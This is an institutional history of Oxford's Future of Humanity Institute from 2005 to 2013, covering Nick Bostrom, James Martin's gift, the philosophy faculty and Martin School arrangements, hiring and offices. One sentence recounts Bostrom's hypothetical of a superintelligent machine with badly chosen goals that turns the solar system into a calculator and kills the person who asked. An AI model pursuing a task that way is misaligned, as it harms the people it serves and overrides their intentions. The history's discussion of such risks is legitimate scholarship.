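# Founding, funding and staffing of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2013

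## Background: Nick Bostrom, his questions and how Oxford is organised

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied what could destroy civilisation, what technology might do to human bodies and minds, and how to reason well about these questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with part of a gift to the university from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI was initially set up for three years and had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. Its closing statement listed existential risk, AI governance and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) among the ideas it had helped to germinate. AI companies, government agencies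 and charities now employ people to work on them. FHI's history from 2005 to 2013 shows what was needed to start such work inside a university, who funded it and what rules it operated under.

### Bostrom before 2005

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, on the southern coast of Sweden. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile for The New Yorker, Khatchadourian (2015) writes that Bostrom hated school, and that in 1989 he came across an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library and decided that he had squandered his life so far. He finished his last school year from home in ten weeks, by special exams. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he studied philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg (1992 to 1994), philosophy and physics at Stockholm (1994 to 1996), and then astrophysics and general relativity at King's College London, where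 he also wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience. He worked on his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000.

The dissertation centred on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last. For example, suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the total number who will ever live looks equally likely beforehand to be 200 billion or 20 trillion. If you are a random draw from that total, your chance of having exactly your place in the order of births is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 20 trillion if it is large. The ratio is 100 to 1, so by Bayes's theorem the small total, and with it an earlier end for humanity, is about 99 per cent likely. The obvious objection is to the random draw, and several of Bostrom's early papers concern when an observer may reason in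 that way. According to Khatchadourian, his advisers respected him, rarely agreed with his conclusions and mostly left him alone.

From 2000 to 2002 Bostrom lectured at Yale on the philosophy of science and, in his last year, on the ethics and policy of new technologies. In 2003 he came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow of the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. His teaching at Oxford already covered the institute's subjects. In 2004 he and Julian Savulescu, a philosopher working on practical ethics, gave a graduate lecture series on human enhancement, artificial beings and the future of humanity. In 2005 Bostrom ran a graduate seminar in applied ethics called "The Future of Humanity".

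Bostrom was also an organiser in the transhumanist movement. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to change the human condition fundamentally, for instance by ending ageing or greatly raising intelligence. The word also covers the study of such technologies' potential benefits and dangers. In 1996 Bostrom discovered the online discussion group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of libertarian transhumanists, and soon afterwards he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. His CV dates the founding to 1997, but *Announcement*, a message he posted in February 1998 (Bostrom 1998), gives the year as 1998 and the aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline".

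That aim predates the institute by seven years. Khatchadourian calls the association less libertarian and more academic in spirit than the Extropians, but it was still a membership movement, and it later had some 4,400 members according to *Nick Bostrom*, an author note on the science-writing website Edge. About a hundred people helped Bostrom write the Transhumanist FAQ, a manifesto of sorts for the association, and he has since remarked on his website that the text feels "from another era". But he had not left the movement behind when he reached Oxford. In April 2005, the year the institute was founded, he published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) under the philosophy faculty's address. The paper traces the movement's roots to prehistoric burials.

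### Existential risk, global catastrophic risk and human enhancement

Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper he wrote at Yale. The paper sorts dangers into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples is a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be dreadful but would not qualify, because humanity could recover.

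In the second half of the definition, Bostrom took humanity's potential to include development into something "posthuman", so a permanent halt to technology would count as an existential disaster even if everyone lived on in comfort. This connects his transhumanism to his concern with extinction, and it helps to explain why one small institute would study both brain-enhancing drugs and the end of the world. A reader who does not share his hope for a posthuman future can still accept the first half, about annihilation. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called the figure subjective.

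Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser category than existential risk. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade, traces *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume he edited with Bostrom, to a stay in Oxford in 2004. In it, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) concede that the term "lacks a sharp definition", but they use it to mean a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people does not count, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million does, even if some region escapes it. They do not draw a line between those sizes. Existential risks are the worst subset. The editors admit that how much worse they are depends on a disputed ethical question about how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. If future lives count in full and one simply adds up the good in them, the loss of all of them outweighs almost everything else.

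In bioethics, human enhancement usually means biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* explains. A stimulant that a healthy student takes to concentrate for longer is enhancement, while corticosteroids are therapy when they let an allergy sufferer breathe normally.

None of these subjects had a settled discipline in 2005, though some were better developed than others. Bioethicists had been writing about enhancement since the 1990s, but its questions involved philosophy, medicine and law. Knowledge of global catastrophes was divided among specialists. Astronomers knew about asteroids and epidemiologists knew about influenza, but they had little professional reason to share their findings. Bostrom and Cirkovic asked whether their book was any more coherent than one on "Gardening,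 Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They argued that it was, because asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere, the same errors of judgement distort people's estimates of very different dangers, and nobody can divide a limited budget sensibly among risks without comparing them.

Existential risk was the hardest case, since humanity cannot learn by trial and error from an event that ends it. Researchers can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts by counting craters, but they have no such record for a lasting world tyranny or a machine that outwits its makers, and must rely on analogy and plausibility. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom gave three reasons why so little work existed: the gravest dangers came from technologies that people had only begun to understand, the subject was unavoidably speculative and crossed disciplines,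 and it was depressing. He wrote that there was more scholarship on the life habits of the dung fly, but this was a quip made while arguing for more research, and he gave no count. But Baum (2009), of Pennsylvania State University, also wrote in a review of the 2008 book that global catastrophic risk had attracted only modest attention, and the Future of Humanity Institute still called the area neglected on its *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, which advertised a conference for July 2008.

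Lacking a clear discipline made the institute harder to fund. Sandberg says funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and at the start the institute had none of these.

### How Oxford works

Oxford is a university with several dozen self-governing colleges, which have their own buildings, endowments and fellows. The university's faculties and departments organise research, lectures and examinations by subject, and the philosophy faculty belongs to the humanities division. The colleges house students and give undergraduates much of their small-group teaching. Many academics belong to both a faculty and a college. Bostrom was a member of the philosophy faculty and a fellow of St Cross, a college for graduate students, and he was a member of the college's governing board from 2005 to 2014.

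Research centres and institutes fit this pattern awkwardly. A centre typically forms around a director and a sum of money. It is not legally separate from the university, so it needs a faculty or department to employ its staff and answer for its accounts. Even a director who raises all the money must therefore hire through the host's procedures. Sandberg recalls that outside faculty members sat on FHI's appointment panels and that the need to make sense to them limited whom the institute could choose.

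Terms of employment differ just as much. The holder of a permanent academic post normally teaches and examines as well as doing research, draws a salary from the regular income of the university or a college (often both), and can expect to stay until retirement. A researcher on a fixed-term contract is usually paid from a particular grant or gift, and the job ends when that money runs out unless someone has found more. Bostrom's British Academy fellowship was for a fixed term, which ended in 2005 according to his CV. A senior title does not necessarily mean a permanent post. Oxford made Bostrom a professor in 2008 through its "recognition of distinction" exercise, which awards the title for a scholar's standing and does not require a vacant chair.

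An applicant for a project grant describes a piece of research in advance, and the funder pays for that research and expects the promised results. In 2005 Bostrom helped write a successful application for such a grant from the European Commission, which fixed the subject as part of a project called "Enhancing Human Capacities". Unrestricted money lets the recipients choose their questions and change their minds later. It is much more useful to people working in an area without established methods, because they may not know at the outset which question will be worth the effort. For the same reason, the giver has to trust them a good deal more.

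Neither kind of funding reaches the researchers in full. The university uses part of its research income to help cover shared expenses such as heating, payroll and the library, which are called overheads or indirect costs. If a donor gives £100,000 and the university keeps 20 per cent, the group has £80,000 to spend. Other funders pay overheads on top of the research budget, and some charities refuse to pay them, so the university has to cover them from other income. The share varies with the funder and the agreement, so the published total for a grant can overstate what a small institute had to spend.

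### The sources

The fullest account of FHI is by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He calls his report an oral history and an epitaph, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete; colleagues contributed, but the perspective is his. Oxford's research repository, which names the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as the publisher, received it on 12 April 2024. That was four days before the closure, so the report is unlikely to be detached. Its great merit is that Sandberg often cites newsletters and web pages from the time, which survive in the Internet Archive, so readers need not rely on his memory for those points.

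Ough, the journalist who wrote *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), has the advantage of being an outsider. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and former staff, some of them unnamed. He writes that the details of the founding are hazy after two decades, and he has only a second-hand anecdote for the best-known story about it. He also quotes Sandberg's report, so when the two agree, they do not always confirm each other independently. Bostrom reproduces the chapter on his website, with Ough's permission. Bostrom's CV is the best single source for dates and sums, but he compiled it himself, and it lists some grants for which he was one of several applicants.

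The university provides very little material beyond the staff profile and the catalogue entry for Sandberg's report. This matters most for the institute's relations with the philosophy faculty. In its closing statement, FHI complained of "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Ough repeats the phrase. The faculty may have had good reasons for what it did, but hardly any are in print.

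## How the institute was founded in 2005

James Martin (1933–2013), whose money started FHI, made his fortune from computer textbooks, seminars for executives and a large IT consultancy, according to *James Martin obituary* (Campbell-Kelly, 2013). The Los Angeles Times (2013) describes him as the only child of a clerical worker and his wife, from the small town of Ashby-de-la-Zouch in the English Midlands. He studied physics at Oxford on a scholarship, joined IBM early in his career and by the 1960s was known as an expert on complex systems. He wrote 104 books and was the best-selling author of books on computing for 25 years, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013). In 1997 he bought an island in Bermuda because he wanted a more remote life.

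He published his best-known book, *The Wired Society*, in the late 1970s. It described how computers and telecommunications would change ordinary life, and it earned a Pulitzer nomination. Martin saw unusually early what the public would use the internet for. Newspapers later gave him too much credit by saying he had predicted the internet before anyone had heard of it, since the research network from which it grew had been running since 1969.

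### What Martin wanted from Oxford

Martin was worried and hopeful about the century ahead. In June 2005, *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) reported his fear that melting ice from Greenland would interfere with the Gulf Stream and make Britain suddenly much colder. "It could happen in 10 years - it could happen in 50," Martin said, and only the slower change would leave time to do much about it. He expected automation, India and China to take many existing jobs, but he was cheerful about the result. He thought people would work less and would need to develop an interest in music, theatre and sport. A year earlier he had predicted nanotechnology, gene-based medicine and cheap miniature weapons of mass destruction. Sandberg remembers him calling this century a "make or break century", in which many separate problems were entangled.

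Martin told Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, that universities were badly prepared for such problems because their researchers had become too specialised. He told Garner that when he was a student, Oxford had encouraged undergraduates to attend lectures outside their own subjects. He had lived far longer in America than in Britain, but he believed an American university would look mainly for technological solutions, and he wanted human ones too.

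Martin got the idea for a gift from a meeting in Bermuda in about 2002 with John Hood, who took it up as soon as he arrived at Oxford as vice-chancellor. Martin had already paid for a smaller body at Oxford, the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which opened in 2004. The new gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* lists climate change, ageing populations, inequality between countries and epidemics among the school's intended subjects. Martin told the paper that leading thinkers should work on problems "which could threaten the future of humanity itself".

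In 2006 James Martin published *The Meaning of the 21st Century*. A writer at the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, suggested reading the book as a manifesto for Martin's work at Oxford.

### How large the gift was

Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million, while newspapers in June 2005 reported £60 million. Both figures probably describe the same sum, since the Oxford Martin School gives the original endowment as $100 million. In June 2005 a pound was worth a little over $1.80, so $100 million was about £55 million, and the £60 million in the press was presumably a round figure. In March 2009, after the pound had fallen sharply, the environmental news site edie converted the $100 million to £71 million. A year later Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* put it at £66 million. Ough's figure therefore looks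 like the 2005 gift converted at a 2009 exchange rate.

The $150 million total in Martin's obituaries includes a second gift, made after FHI began. In March 2009 he offered up to $50 million to match new donations, and within a year 30 donors had given enough to claim all of it.

The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* calls the 2005 gift the largest benefaction in the university's more than 900-year history. This is true of single gifts before adjusting for inflation. The Independent noted that the Wolfson Foundation had given Oxford £75 million, but over 40 years. It also mentioned the fortune of Cecil Rhodes, worth about £3.3 million in 1907. The 2005 gift was about eighteen times that sum, but prices rose by far more between 1907 and 2005, so Rhodes left more in real terms, although his money went to scholarships.

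### How Bostrom got a share

Two accounts describe how some of this money reached Bostrom. In the simpler one, which Ough tells first, Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, his fellow lecturer on human enhancement, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom hoped the plan could include his own subjects and made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. He had already come across Martin. His British Academy fellowship ended in 2005, which gave him a practical reason to look for money.

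FHI's staff preferred a story about a dinner. Oxford would seat wealthy donors beside academics likely to interest them, and at one such dinner Bostrom is supposed to have talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism. An unnamed veteran of the institute told Ough that Martin was "blown away". *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the magazine version of Ough's history, puts the two men in neighbouring seats. Ough calls the story "lore" in both versions.

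The first account is better supported. Ough does not say who told him about Savulescu's tip or the approach to the development office, but he interviewed Bostrom, who took part in both. His only evidence for the dinner is a second-hand anecdote. Martin died before Ough wrote, and Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when. Bostrom's remark suggests there were several dinners, so the story may well have grown out of a real conversation. Sandberg could not have witnessed a dinner that led to the grant, because he first came to Oxford in July 2005 for his job interview.

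Bostrom did not give Martin the idea of funding research on the future at Oxford. Martin and Hood had discussed a school in about 2002, before Bostrom arrived in Oxford, and Martin had paid for his first institute there by 2004. The magazine version could leave the impression that Bostrom talked him into his great gift at dinner, because it says the gift came "some time later". Bostrom may have persuaded him that a little of the money should go to the study of humanity's long-term future.

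In July 2005 CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported that the School was funding its institutes "on the basis of project outlines with clearly defined objectives". The article, *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, took its description from the School's website. If FHI followed the usual route, somebody wrote such an outline for it, and an enjoyable evening with the donor would not have been enough to secure the funding. This fits the approach to the development office and Bostrom's insistence, as Ough reports it, that there was no single turning point.

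Bostrom planned FHI and set its direction, though some sources give Martin a larger part in its founding. When the Lifeboat Foundation (2007), an American non-profit concerned with existential risks, gave Martin an award, it called FHI "his" institute and said that he had founded it. Martin did make the institute possible, and Sandberg recalls that he spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

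Heather Bradshaw-Martin, who then worked at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, helped Bostrom with the practical work of setting up the institute. Sandberg reproduces a page from her notebook where she tried out possible names, and he credits her and Bostrom jointly with the choice. Ough mentions only Bostrom. The notebook is better evidence than anyone's recollection because she wrote in it while the name was still undecided.

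### A permanent school and a three-year institute

Martin endowed the School with £60 million, which was meant to yield about £3 million a year, or 5 per cent. The School would invest the capital and spend only the return, so the income could continue indefinitely. It used this income to make grants. FHI had no endowment from Martin but received one of these grants, at first for three years.

CORDIS describes the design as a hub with "changeable spokes". The hub was a director, a small office and about ten fellows, and the spokes were research institutes on subjects such as ageing, the environment or the future of the mind. Only the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which was supposed to connect the others, was exempt from the three-year limit. The School could therefore stop funding an institute and put the money into another subject without breaking any promise, and FHI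 had no claim on the capital however well it did.

Each institute's share was also modest. If ten institutes had split the whole £3 million equally, with nothing left for the hub, each would have had £300,000 a year. Ough says FHI's grant was enough for "a few people for three years".

Three years is a common length for a research grant, and the limit made sense for the School because nobody could know in 2005 which of the new institutes would produce anything. It suited FHI less well, since Bostrom would have to show results or find other donors before he could be sure that his approach worked. The School kept funding FHI well beyond 2008, although its own pages give different years, 2012 and 2015, for when the funding ended.

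### The first web page

Bostrom announced the new institute on his personal website, on a page marked as under construction. The undated page is probably from the summer of 2005, because Bostrom promised job advertisements "in the near future" and Sandberg had his interview that July. Bostrom got the School's name slightly wrong, calling it "the James Martin School for the 21st Century", and shortened the institute's name to OXFHI. By October the institute had its own website and the abbreviation had changed to FHI.

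The Future of Humanity Institute said on this page that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". In the October version, "understanding" became "understanding and evaluating". The institute planned to combine scientific methods, philosophical techniques and ethical analysis, and to look for places where a moderate investment of resources could bring enormous benefits. The page named only one person, the director, and said he was available for media interviews.

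The research was to begin with four programmes, each set out as a list of questions:

- *Global catastrophic risks* asked what most threatens the survival of the human species, which other dangers could be catastrophic worldwide, how probable they are, and whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them. It also asked what methods such research would need.
- *Maximizing human potential* was about using science, medicine and technology to improve thinking, mood, healthy lifespan and reproductive choices. One of its questions was how to tell in advance whether an intervention would genuinely improve someone's life.
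- *Ethics and public perception of human enhancement* dealt with what people in different cultures think of such changes, whether their judgments are justified or biased, and what follows for public policy.
- *The impacts of future technologies and human transformation* covered artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing (building objects with molecular precision), along with the long-term consequences of changing human nature.

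The second and third of the four programmes were about human enhancement and contained eight of the page's seventeen questions. The fourth overlapped with them, since the more radical forms of enhancement would change human nature. The page mentioned artificial intelligence once, as an example. It did not use the phrase "existential risk", though its question about the survival of the species dealt with much of the same subject.

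This balance reflects Bostrom's interests at the time and those of the people around him in Oxford. The page said that the institute would supply a background "missing from contemporary bioethical and biopolitical discussions", so it was addressing people who already argued about genetics, drugs and medicine. Bostrom also had an ally on enhancement nearby in Savulescu. Enhancement was a less obvious match for Martin's School. It was not among the main problems that the newspapers listed in June, and Martin had told Garner that he wanted to get beyond technological solutions. But he had predicted gene-based medicine himself, and Sandberg says that FHI's job within the School was to look for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes took more specific ones.

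The fourth programme ended with the question of what one can conclude from "alleged probabilistic coherence-constraints", which are arguments that certain beliefs about the future conflict with other things we believe. Examples are the Doomsday Argument and Bostrom's simulation argument. According to the simulation argument, if advanced civilisations commonly survive and run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we should suspect that we do too. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept that such civilisations are rare or that they hardly ever run the simulations. The page also mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old galaxy. One possible answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, which would be a bad sign for ours. Bostrom had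 stated openly that he meant to do this kind of research, though a donor worried about the Gulf Stream may not have expected to fund it.

### June, October or November

The founding date depends on what one counts. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives June 2005, when the university announced Martin's gift, and treats the institute as part of the School from the beginning. Sandberg dates the first version of FHI's website to October, based on a copy the Internet Archive made on 13 October, though the site may have been up earlier. November comes from FHI's first achievements report, which counts the institute's publications from November 2005 to July 2007.

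June 2005 is a good starting date for the School but slightly early for a working institute. FHI still got going sooner than the School had planned. The Independent had reported that research programmes would start in October 2006, but Bostrom was interviewing candidates in July 2005 and Sandberg was working there by the following January. November 2005 is the most useful date for the start of research, because FHI itself chose it when it had to report on its work. Its staff still thought of FHI as new in October 2006, when they held a joint workshop with another Oxford ethics programme, partly "to celebrate their first few months", as their newsletter put it.

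## The three Oxford bodies that housed the institute

On the first web page of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom described it as part of the Martin School and did not mention the philosophy faculty. After its conference of July 2008, FHI described itself as part of both. The faculty employed the staff, and the School provided the first grant. Neither description included the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, although FHI shared offices with the Centre in its first years and, as Sandberg puts it, "incubated inside and alongside" it.

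### What the philosophy faculty controlled

The School's money did not make FHI an employer. According to *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first ten years, the School supported only teams based within the university. FHI therefore still needed a host, and Bostrom's own faculty was the obvious choice.

The faculty gave FHI an administration and the standing of Oxford philosophy. In return, FHI had to follow the faculty's procedures and produce work that other academics would recognise as research. Sandberg recalls that in the early years members felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, and sometimes took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills and fit in. He does not say how much of this pressure came from the faculty and how much from funders.

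In November 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow at FHI, answered readers' questions beneath *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He called FHI "a standard university research institute", where people pursued their own projects and met to exchange ideas. He said it followed the university's criteria for transparency and judged itself largely by how many of its papers were accepted and by attendance at conferences. Armstrong made FHI sound much more ordinary than Sandberg does in his report, which dwells on the institute's tolerance for eccentrics.

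The faculty had power over FHI through appointments, contracts and accounts. Faculty staff interviewed candidates, and FHI could spend a grant only after the money reached an account within the faculty. The faculty could also close FHI by letting contracts run out, as it did after late 2023, according to FHI's closing statement.

The hosts were hard to tell apart in everyday administration. On its *Contacts* page, FHI told people with questions about its work on global catastrophic risks to write to a "James Martin Projects Officer" in Suite 8 of Littlegate House. The job title came from the School's donor, and the office was in the building that FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre. In 2008 FHI printed the same telephone number beside a philosophy faculty e-mail address. The plural "Projects" probably referred to FHI and the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences (BEP), which the School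 also funded. In its first newsletter, BEP (2006) called FHI its "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty".

### The Martin School and the "so what?" question

FHI was the James Martin 21st Century School's institute for long-term, overarching issues. The School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* shows how much narrower the other institutes' subjects were. One institute studied whether beams of protons or carbon ions could destroy tumours with less radiation reaching healthy tissue. Another combined computer models with ocean chemistry to study how the sea would respond to a changing carbon cycle. FHI, by contrast, could ask which of many dangers deserved attention first and whether people were estimating them sensibly.

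This role gave FHI no authority over the other institutes. It was one of fifteen institutes and programmes in the James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009), and by the winter of 2010 there were thirty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2010). When the School sorted them under four themes in 2010, it put FHI under "ethics and governance", beside groups working on armed conflict, bioethics, and mind and machine. The School said the themes were not binding, but it did not single out FHI as the institute with an overview of the others.

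Besides grants, the School gave FHI publicity and probably contacts. Sandberg mentions that FHI's researchers took part in demography workshops and gave technical support to the pharmacology department. He does not explain how these links arose, but the School is a likely source, since it had an institute on ageing populations and the pharmacologist Susan Greenfield directed its Institute for the Future of the Mind. In March 2009 the School also used its newsletter to publicise LessWrong, then a new "sister" to FHI's blog on rationality, Overcoming Bias.

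The School's demand in return became clearer under Ian Goldin, an economist. He was its founding director from September 2006, according to the Oxford Martin School's *How can ideas change the world?* (2012), and so inherited FHI. Sandberg says Goldin expected researchers not only to produce excellent research but also to answer the "so what?" question by explaining how their work could change the world.

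The School's published conditions for support also required research to be of the highest academic quality, deal with a problem of global scale, be impossible without the School's help and have "a real impact beyond academia". Goldin wrote in a brochure for the Oxford Martin School that its success depended on its relevance and its ability to communicate ideas. He told Boulton, in *Alison Boulton meets the founding director of Oxford University’s Martin School*, that turning findings into something useful often requires leading politicians and business people to act. He had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he could meet many of them at once.

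The School wanted its academics to talk to people outside universities. In 2009 Julian Savulescu, who directed BEP, gave a talk at Davos on ageing, and the School issued a policy briefing based on it, titled "Why we need a war on ageing". In 2010 Bostrom helped the School and Cushing Academy, a secondary school in Massachusetts, develop a curriculum on the major trends of the century, which other schools could use for free. The School's newsletter also listed his interview with The Observer about preparing society for catastrophes.

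Goldin's demand was familiar to FHI. A year before Goldin arrived, Bostrom had promised on his web page "conclusions of practical relevance" and discussion with industry and non-profit organisations. Sandberg remembers the policy as more of a help than a burden, because the School was happy to pay for outreach anywhere in the world if an institute had a good answer, which encouraged FHI to be ambitious.

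FHI found it harder than many of its neighbours to show that its research had made a difference. By 2015 the School could report that its vaccine researchers had been part of the collaboration behind a new meningitis B vaccine, which had just joined Britain's childhood immunisation scheme. The same report's entry on FHI lists institutes that its research had inspired and official bodies that its staff had helped to inform, including the World Bank and the UK Cabinet Office, but no policy that had changed as a result. Armstrong wrote in 2012 that FHI's researchers often spoke to government and military people, who "nod wisely and ask pertinent questions", but that he and his colleagues were not sure how much this affected policy. Part of the difficulty is that a government that takes good advice about a rare catastrophe may see no clear result for decades.

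### The workshop of 21 July 2008

FHI's joint workshop with the Policy Foresight Programme is an example of cooperation within the School. Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired British diplomat, directed the programme, which belonged to the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization. That institute was in Oxford's business school, as IFTF's *Visit to the James Martin Institute* notes, and was meant to connect the School's other institutes. Here it did so by bringing a group from the philosophy faculty into a series of policy meetings. Tickell's programme also held meetings on other subjects, including one on nuclear technology in 2009 at which Martin showed an extract from his film.

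The one-day workshop took place on 21 July, right after FHI's three-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, so many of the specialists were already in town. Tickell had also lectured at the conference, according to the programme of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, says the workshop was meant to bring academics and policymakers together to discuss what governments, particularly the British government, could do immediately to make society more resilient.

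The School provided the venue and Tickell took the chair. Bostrom opened the day by summarising the conference. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an unpaid research associate of FHI, spoke next. The director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Californian centre independent of the School, also gave a talk. FHI supplied much of the expertise, while Tickell presumably had better contacts in government than FHI, a small group of philosophers and scientists that was only three years old.

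FHI later published the record in its technical report series, with Tickell as first author and a note that the views were not necessarily those of FHI. It runs to 19 pages and begins with a page of recommendations for government. The Oxford Martin School announced the report on 29 August, less than six weeks after the event, in *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published* (2008).

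This let FHI meet Goldin's demand with little extra work. Its staff could concentrate on the academic conference and add a day for policymakers in a format that Tickell's programme already used. It is much less clear whether any official acted on the recommendations.

### Savulescu and the Uehiro Centre

The Uehiro Centre, founded in 2003, gave FHI a recognised field to belong to. Practical ethics is the part of philosophy that deals with actual decisions, such as whether to allow athletes to take performance-enhancing drugs or scientists to use embryos in research. FHI's subjects were usually more futuristic than the Centre's, but Sandberg recalls a shared understanding that all of them fell within practical ethics, which could cover global policy and future generations as well as decisions at the hospital bedside. This made it easier to explain why a philosophy faculty should employ people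 to study human survival or memory-enhancing drugs. It helped less with some of Bostrom's other interests, such as the Doomsday Argument, a puzzle that does not arise from a practical decision.

Savulescu was important to FHI both as head of the Uehiro Centre and as director of BEP. The groups worked closely together in FHI's first year. BEP's first newsletter, from June 2006, describes their weekly graduate seminar, held on Tuesday afternoons in term, on topics relevant to both BEP and FHI. Graduates and visiting professors presented new work for criticism. That term's topics were to include the moral status of the embryo and cognitive enhancement, which aims to improve memory, attention and reasoning. Discussions in an earlier term had helped shape a book on human enhancement that Savulescu was preparing with Bostrom.

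In March 2006 Savulescu also spoke about methods in applied ethics at an FHI workshop. In May he took part in a workshop on cognitive enhancement at St Cross, Bostrom's college. Researchers from Oxford and Stockholm met there as part of ENHANCE, the EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement, whose Oxford team was made up of FHI and the Uehiro Centre. BEP was also FHI's partner in the October 2006 launch event.

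Sandberg does not mention any conditions that the Centre attached to its help. The Centre had no say over FHI's contracts or FHI's grant from the School, so Savulescu's influence on FHI was personal and intellectual. In return for its help, the Centre got collaboration. BEP had only just appointed a deputy director and three research fellows, and FHI's few researchers were useful colleagues for a group of that size. Savulescu and Bostrom already agreed on much about enhancement, and with their groups in the same building they could easily do more work on it together.

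### Littlegate House

The building was Littlegate House, an office block on St Ebbe's Street in central Oxford. Sandberg describes it as labyrinthine and remembers it housing various small university centres and research groups in 2007. Ough calls it ugly and short of windows. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who sometimes visited, is said to have joked that the lack of windows would make FHI easier for humanity's descendants to simulate. Sandberg did enjoy the view of Pembroke College's garden across the street.

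FHI's offices were separate from the School's, which by 2010 were at 34 Broad Street. FHI's researchers were most likely to meet the Uehiro Centre's ethicists in the corridor. The Centre's successor, the Uehiro Oxford Institute, still had much of two floors of Littlegate House in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

At some point FHI moved downstairs to bigger rooms in the same building. The first offices had whiteboards, but Sandberg had insisted on more, and in the new offices whiteboards surrounded a central room in what he called a "200-degree panorama". Researchers used them to work out ideas together and left the interesting ones up for days or weeks. They named the room after James Martin and hung his picture there after he died in 2013.

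Ough dates the move to "2011 or so", which is probably too early. In November 2012 Armstrong wrote, "We want to move downstairs in our building". He was describing his own office at the time, whereas Ough was giving a rough date more than a decade later. Unless FHI moved downstairs twice, it left its first rooms at the very end of 2012 at the earliest, and more likely in 2013 or later. FHI therefore did nearly all its early work upstairs and used the famous whiteboard room mostly after the period covered here.

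### Who had to agree to a research post

Anders Sandberg's appointment in 2005 shows how power over hiring at FHI was divided. Martin's School had agreed to pay for the institute, and Bostrom knew what kind of researcher he wanted, but he could not simply offer Sandberg a job. In July Sandberg travelled to Oxford for an interview in the philosophy faculty's Ryle Room, where faculty staff assessed him. He explained some neuroscience to them and told them he could also design websites.

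Sandberg got the job. The six months before he started may have been due more to his move from Sweden than to Oxford's procedures. Neither he nor Ough mentions anyone from the School or the Uehiro Centre taking part in the decision. The School had already approved the grant, and the Centre became important later, when Sandberg needed a desk and people to talk to.

The arrangement worked less well for senior candidates whose disciplines belonged to other faculties, such as computer science or economics. Sandberg writes that such appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange". The institute was part of the Martin School, which existed to bring disciplines together. The School could fund a mixed team, but it had no authority over the faculties' appointments.

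Before FHI could use an outside donor's money to pay a researcher, the donor had to agree to the grant, the university had to accept it, and the faculty then had to make it available in FHI's account. For one small grant, this last step alone took 308 e-mails. One of FHI's administrators proposed the "Oxford" as a unit of work, equal to reading and writing 308 e-mails. Sandberg tells the story in his account of FHI's last years and does not date the grant, so it may not be typical of the period before 2013, when FHI was smaller and its relations with the faculty seem to have been easier.

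## Where the money came from and how secure it was

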